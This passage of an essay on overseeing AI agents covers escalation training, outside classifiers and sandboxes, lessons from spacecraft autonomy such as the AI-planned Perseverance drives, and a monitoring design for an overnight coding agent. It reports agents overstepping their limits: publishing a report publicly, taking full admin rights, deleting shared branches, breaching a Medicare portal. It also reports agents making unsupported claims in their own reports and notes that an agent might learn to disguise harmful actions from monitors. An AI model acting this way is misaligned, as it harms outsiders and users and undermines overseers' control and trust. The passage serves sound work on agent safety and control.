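One remedy is to train the model to recognize when it needs help. In *Act or Escalate?*, models made nearly optimal decisions when they were given the costs of mistakes and of human review, along with more time to reason. Further training on examples worked even better, and the improvement carried over to new subjects and different costs.

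Those were yes-or-no predictions with known penalties, however. An agent working on a large program may face hundreds of small uncertainties, and nobody has told it how serious each mistake would be.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) studies how to choose which questions to ask. It analyses 700 software tasks with missing information to find which kinds of information most affect success. It measures this effect with the Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding one piece of information, taken over every order in which the pieces could be added.

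Suppose an agent fixes a bug 20% of the time with no extra information, 40% with the error message, 30% with the software's version number, and 70% with both. The error message adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The version number adds 10 or 30 points, so its value is 20. If the user will answer only one question, the agent should ask for the error message. The researchers also train models to consider whether the user is likely to know the answer, which would have helped with Browne's file names.

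Commercial models have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor points but holds off on consequential decisions until it gets an answer.

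An agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer loses less by asking, so it should ask more often. In the earlier example, if the penalty for a question were 0.2 points instead of 1, the agent should ask whenever its chance of failure exceeded 2% instead of 10%. The penalty can't fall to zero, because someone still has to read the question.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of questions on *PersonaCUABench*'s information tasks, which partly supports OpenAI's description. But the rate was only 23%, and the benchmark's results on the value of asking were mixed, so it is hard to say how much higher the rate should be.

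### Rules that force a pause

The other remedy is a check outside the model, which can stop an action even when the agent sees no reason to ask. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own working environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the agent cannot make progress.

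A stricter rule applies to sending code or passwords to an outside destination. The classifier is never supposed to approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule is fixed, but the classifier still has to recognize when an action falls under it.

Anthropic gives examples from its staff's use of Claude. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Claude had a plausible reason for each action and might not have seen anything to ask about.

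A check can also stop harmless work. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions had at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

A sandbox is a simpler outside limit, an isolated environment where the agent can reach only what its user has allowed. It doesn't depend on a classifier's judgment, but Anthropic notes that users have to configure it for every new capability, which makes it laborious to maintain.

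OpenAI tested two models on computer tasks it had selected to provoke misbehaviour, with and without an outside check called Auto-review. The published results allow a rough comparison between using a better model and adding an outside check. The table shows the rate of unsafe results.

| Model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

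GPT-6 Astra without the check did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol with it. The check removed about four fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's. Perhaps the failures that remain in a better model are harder for the check to detect. The two models differ in many ways, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from learning when to ask or stop.

The two remedies also suit different mistakes. An outside check can block a deletion, but it is unlikely to notice that an agent has misunderstood which report the user wants. Training the agent to ask is more useful there, and in *AM-Bench*, clarification helped most when the goal was unclear. It hardly helped with broken constraints, where an outside check looks more promising because the agent doesn't have to suspect that a rule exists.

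Even a strict outside rule can fail if it checks the wrong thing. A list of approved websites might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because a public statistics portal is a reasonable place to research medical spending, and the agent sent its instructions through the portal's public interface. To prevent the breach, a check would have had to examine what the agent was sending as well as where it was sending it.

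## Which spacecraft practices work for AI agents

In December 2025, a language model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover. It had much less freedom than the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because engineers checked its plans before the rover acted on them. Some spacecraft practices, like this check, suit AI agents, but others depend on conditions that agents don't meet.

### A language model plans two drives on Mars

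Rover drivers normally plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the models studied orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. Engineers had given Claude data and experience from years of driving, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticized and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rovers' programming language.

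The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that covered more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's expected position and possible hazards. Drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Claude had only orbital images of a narrow corridor between sand ripples along the route. The drivers had ground-level images that showed the ripples more clearly, so they plotted that part more precisely. Another review of the orbital images might not have revealed the need for this change.

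The rover could still reject parts of the plan, depending on its drive mode. Maimone and colleagues explain that in its standard self-driving mode, it avoids obstacles it sees and "keepout zones" marked by people. In a more cautious mode it stops at an obstacle, and in an unguarded mode it follows the path from Earth regardless of what its cameras show. JPL's animation of the 10 December drive shows the rover considering several paths, so it was not just following a line from Earth. It could also stop if it tilted or slipped too much.

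But the rover is poor at recognizing sand. In McKinsey's *Mars exploration pushes the boundaries of AI*, JPL roboticist Vandi Verma says that it detects boulders and craters well but has more trouble with texture, so people mark sandy areas for it to avoid. A slip limit stops the rover only once its wheels are slipping, which may be too late. The Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. By marking the sand, drivers protect the rover from a hazard it might not detect in time.

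Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Two successful drives are too few to tell whether Claude plans better or worse than people do, especially as people corrected its route. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time, which would help the rover's depleted robotics team. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, about half the team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the team replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts.

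Anthropic also expects drivers to need less training. That could weaken the review, because the drivers needed skill to spot the problem at the ripples. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skills they need to oversee the rest.

In October 2026, NASA still described Perseverance as driving between waypoints selected by planners on Earth. This doesn't show whether starting from an AI draft became routine, because planners who did so would still fit that description. The onboard planner, which uses no language model, had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026).

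Other space projects also give language models little authority. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) tests an assistant that can run a route planner for scientists but cannot change or override it. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) uses its model for satellite fleets only as a copilot.

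### How agents differ from spacecraft

Deep Space 1's alarms came from sensors that measured temperature, power and other physical quantities, but an AI agent often writes the only report on its own work. That report can contain unsupported claims, as the lunar-rover assistant shows. When the researchers asked how much of a 24-hour limit the plan left unused, the GPT-5.4 version correctly answered 3.85 hours. The Claude Opus 4.8 version added that one part of the route had contributed 1.4 hours to the margin, a figure that no tool had produced. Even for GPT-5.4, the data supported only 90.9% of factual claims. At that rate, a report with 20 claims would contain about two unsupported ones.

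A second model isn't necessarily a good check. On 50 responses, Opus 4.8's judgments matched the researchers' own 87.8% of the time, while GPT-5.4's matched only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Reviewers therefore need some evidence not written by the agent, such as test results and network logs.

An agent can also do far more things than a rover. Engineers know every command a rover accepts, but a coding agent can write new programs as it works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a series of individually permitted actions may get around a control. People also don't always agree on which actions are risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

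Wrecking a rover mainly hurts the space agency that accepted the risk, but an AI agent can delete a customer's files or break into a stranger's server. When an organization weighs the risk of letting an agent continue, it should therefore count losses to people who never agreed to that risk.

Stopping is also less reliably safe for an AI agent than for a spacecraft. An agent that pauses while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither.

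AI agents have some advantages over spacecraft. With no signal delay, a person can veto an action before it happens. Storage is cheap enough to keep nearly every record, and engineers can test an agent on many copies of a system at once.

### A thousand agents and too few reviewers

Europa Clipper's team cannot install a bigger antenna on the spacecraft. With AI agents, the shortage is of human attention, and an organization can buy more of that by hiring reviewers. The amount it needs just for false alarms is

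hours per day = agents × false alarms per agent per day × minutes per alarm / 60

If 1,000 agents each raise one false alarm a day, and each alarm takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 50 hours a day. That would fill the working days of more than six people, not counting time spent on real problems.

One false alarm per agent a day is also a fairly low rate. If each agent takes 200 actions a day, only 0.5% of them are wrongly flagged. If 1% were, the reviewers would need 100 hours.

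Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve reviewer fatigue. In a demonstration in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, safety was highest when the software escalated only some actions, because reviewers got tired when it escalated more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping each reviewer's load and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed the cap.

Organizations can also make better use of each question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends that agents send their questions through a central system that accounts for the attention each one uses, and withdraw any they answer themselves. Its model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess, so the benefit may be smaller in practice than the model predicts.

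A thousand agents running the same model may all make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) describes this concern in nuclear power, where a software fault can affect every identical copy of a control system. A faulty update could therefore set off hundreds of alarms in one morning, although a reviewer who understands one of them may be able to resolve the rest quickly.

### Testing the practices one at a time

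#### Limits outside the software

Earth Observing-1's agent could not bypass the satellite's older flight software, and engineers knew which commands could do permanent damage. AI agents can have the first safeguard, limits they cannot bypass. *AOI* (2026) divides cloud-computing work among three agents. The first directs the work but cannot run commands, the second investigates but cannot change anything, and the third can run only commands on an approved list. The system's structure enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agents following instructions.

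Identifying irreversible actions is harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule, under which an agent escalates if

chance of success < threshold, or the action is irreversible, or cost > limit

Under this rule, an agent has to ask before an irreversible action even if it is sure it is right. This needn't produce many requests. According to Darwin's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, or four out of 500.

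But something has to recognize those four. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

An outside limit is the spacecraft practice that transfers best to AI agents, because it can work even when the agent misjudges its own actions. Its main weakness is that agents usually have no tested replacement. In aerospace, engineers can use what *GURU* calls the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler, verified controller takes over when a more capable one nears the edge of its safe range. There is no verified controller for writing software or planning a marketing campaign, and *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods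 to language models as an open question. When an outside limit stops an agent, a person may therefore have to finish the job.

#### Ranking by criteria and novelty

AEGIS and DEMUD compared similar things, such as rocks or spectra, measured in the same way. A bad choice usually wasted only a laser shot or some radio time. An agent's actions are more varied, but software can still compare some of them. For example, it can rank code changes by how many files they affect and whether they involve payments.

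Ranking is useful for deciding what a reviewer sees first, but a low rank shouldn't count as approval. A dangerous command can look ordinary, just as ulexite did in the Europa test, and the agent may carry it out while the reviewer is looking at something else. Unlike a rock, an agent might also adapt to the ranking. If developers trained it to avoid flags, it might learn to make harmful actions look normal.

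DEMUD lists the wavelengths behind each choice, a practice worth copying in AI agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a reviewer who gets only a risk score has to repeat the investigation or trust the score.

#### Audit samples

A spacecraft can send a random sample of the data it rejected only if it still has that data and has room on the link. This is easier with AI agents, because an organization can keep full records and choose its sample later.

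The organization can test the reviewers at the same time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known mistakes into the queue and measuring how many of them the reviewers catch. Without such a test, a clean audit could mean that the agent did well or that the reviewers weren't paying attention.

Agent teams should therefore use audits more than spacecraft teams have. Audits can estimate how often an agent fails, but they usually find a mistake after it has happened, so the agent's permissions still have to prevent the worst damage.

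#### Graded alerts and an "all well" signal

Deep Space 1 signaled its health with tones, including one that meant all was well, which did not depend on anyone's written account. A separate program can send similar alerts about an AI agent, based on test results, file changes and network traffic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent instead of relying on its reports.

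Spacecraft alerts work well for AI agents, but people can learn less from an agent's "all well" signal than from a spacecraft's. Voltage and temperature reveal a good deal about a spacecraft's health, while an agent can run normally all night and produce the wrong sales total. An agent's signal should mean only that the agent is running, making progress and staying within its limits. Tests and people have to judge whether its work is good.

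#### A safe waiting state

Safe mode works for many different faults because a spacecraft always needs power, a safe temperature and contact with Earth. AI agents have no safe state that works for every task, so developers have to design one for each kind of task.

Developers can often make an agent safe to interrupt by having it work on a copy and apply its changes all at once or not at all. If the agent stops halfway, the original is untouched. Similarly, the agent can leave emails in a drafts folder until someone approves them. For a task that is dangerous to interrupt, such as moving records between live databases, the agent should ask its questions before it starts.

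With these arrangements, an agent can usually pause safely, but the situation may change before it resumes, for instance if a colleague edits the same files. The agent should check for such changes before continuing, much as AEGIS drops a target if the rover's arm has moved since AEGIS chose the rock.

#### Staged authority

The Earth Observing-1 team could build trust in its software because it knew which version it was testing. Even so, a new version crashed after a year of good results. Companies often replace AI models within months, and an agent with memory can change without an update. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that an agent may no longer behave as it did when people approved it.

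Each stage of authority should therefore apply to a particular model with particular tools, and a new model should start with less authority. The Perseverance team took similar caution with new driving software, which the rover began using in August 2025. Engineers couldn't finish testing the software beforehand because they had removed some motors from the rover's twin on Earth for other tests. Maimone and colleagues explain that the team kept the new features switched off until it had tested them.

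Agents are easier to test repeatedly than spacecraft. Earth Observing-1's team ran each main task five times, while a company could give an agent 300 test tasks in a night. If the agent passed them all, its failure rate on similar tasks would probably be below 1%.

Staging can hold back useful work, but a company can limit this by moving quickly through the stages for tasks that are easy to undo. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true of typical tasks, but it is little evidence that models would avoid the rare action that does serious damage.

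#### Agreed steps after an anomaly

Earth Observing-1's teams could set deadlines for their investigations because the satellite was safe under conventional control while they worked. An organization can make similar plans for its agents by deciding who may stop them, withdraw their access and undo their changes, and who will do the work until the agents return.

An organization that runs AI agents should be more cautious about copying the deadline after which the satellite resumes work even if nobody has explained the fault. The people who accepted the risk of resuming were responsible for the satellite. If an agent has harmed an outsider, the plan should require the organization to tell that person promptly and to keep the agent off until it has found the cause or removed the access that made the harm possible. A deadline makes more sense when the agent works in an isolated copy and the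 worst likely result is wasted time.

A strict version of this rule could be very expensive, because a fault in one agent may be a reason to stop every agent that runs the same model. The expense gives an organization a motive to describe serious faults as minor. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as serious or minor makes this harder, especially if the team that profits from the agents doesn't write the definitions alone.

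### A coding agent overnight

Suppose a coding agent works from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. replacing an online shop's payment software. A reviewer has an hour the next morning, enough to check ten items at six minutes each.

The agent has these permissions:

- It may read and edit its own copy of the shop's code and run tests with invented customers.
- It needs approval to add its changes to the shop's main code or to alter a database that other people use.
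- It has no access to real customer data, live payments or the open internet. It can download other people's software only from a store that the company has already checked.

The agent's account enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent misunderstands an instruction. The account also expires at 8 a.m., which stops the agent much as a back-up command switched off Deep Space 1's engine.

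A separate program, the monitor, sets the alert level. The agent can raise the level but can't lower it.

| Level | Example | What happens overnight | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The agent is making progress within its limits | The monitor records a signal every 15 minutes | Nobody |
| Interesting | The agent made an assumption that is easy to reverse | The agent continues | The reviewer, if there is time |
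| Important | Part of the work needs an answer or approval | The agent leaves that part and works on another | The reviewer, in the morning |
| Urgent | The agent tries to reach customer data | The monitor cuts off the agent's access and pauses it | An engineer on call, within 15 minutes |

If the agent has no other useful work, it enters its waiting state. It finishes or reverses the current step, saves its work in the copy, and shuts down any test servers it started. The shop keeps running on the old code. Before resuming, the agent checks whether anyone has changed the main code.

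The company also plans for three kinds of silence. If the agent sends no signal for 30 minutes, the monitor cuts off its access and adds the problem to the morning list. If the monitor itself fails, the agent's access expires within 30 minutes because the monitor is no longer renewing it. If the engineer on call doesn't answer an urgent alert, the system calls a second person while the agent stays paused, since the agent never treats silence as approval.

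By morning, the agent has three changes that require approval. It also raised 14 questions and alerts during the night, but it found the answers to six questions and withdrew them. Three others concerned the same discount rule, so the monitor merged them, which leaves six. The reviewer's ten places go to:

| Places | Items |
|---|---|
| 3 | Required approvals |
| 4 | Questions and alerts, ranked by how much harm a wrong guess could do |
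| 1 | The change least like the agent's earlier work |
| 2 | Changes chosen at random from those that nothing flagged |

The two remaining questions wait. Each item includes the code change, the test results and the reason for any flag, with the agent's explanation shown separately. About once a week, the company replaces one of the random changes with a planted mistake.

Required approvals come first, because the agent must not skip one when the list is full. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) similarly limits an agent's optional questions without counting the confirmations its rules require. On a busy night, approvals can take up to eight places, but never the two random ones. Any remaining approvals wait, and the changes that need them stay in the copy.

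A reviewer who checks two random unflagged changes a night learns little at first. If one unflagged change in 50 contains a serious mistake, the reviewer has about a 55% chance of seeing at least one among the 40 changes checked over 20 nights. A company that ran the same agent on 100 similar projects could combine the samples, which would give it a 98% chance of seeing one among the 200 changes checked in a single night. It could not combine the approvals, because each depends on the details of its project. At an hour per project, the company would need 100 hours of review every morning, so it would have to hire more reviewers, shorten the lists or run fewer agents.
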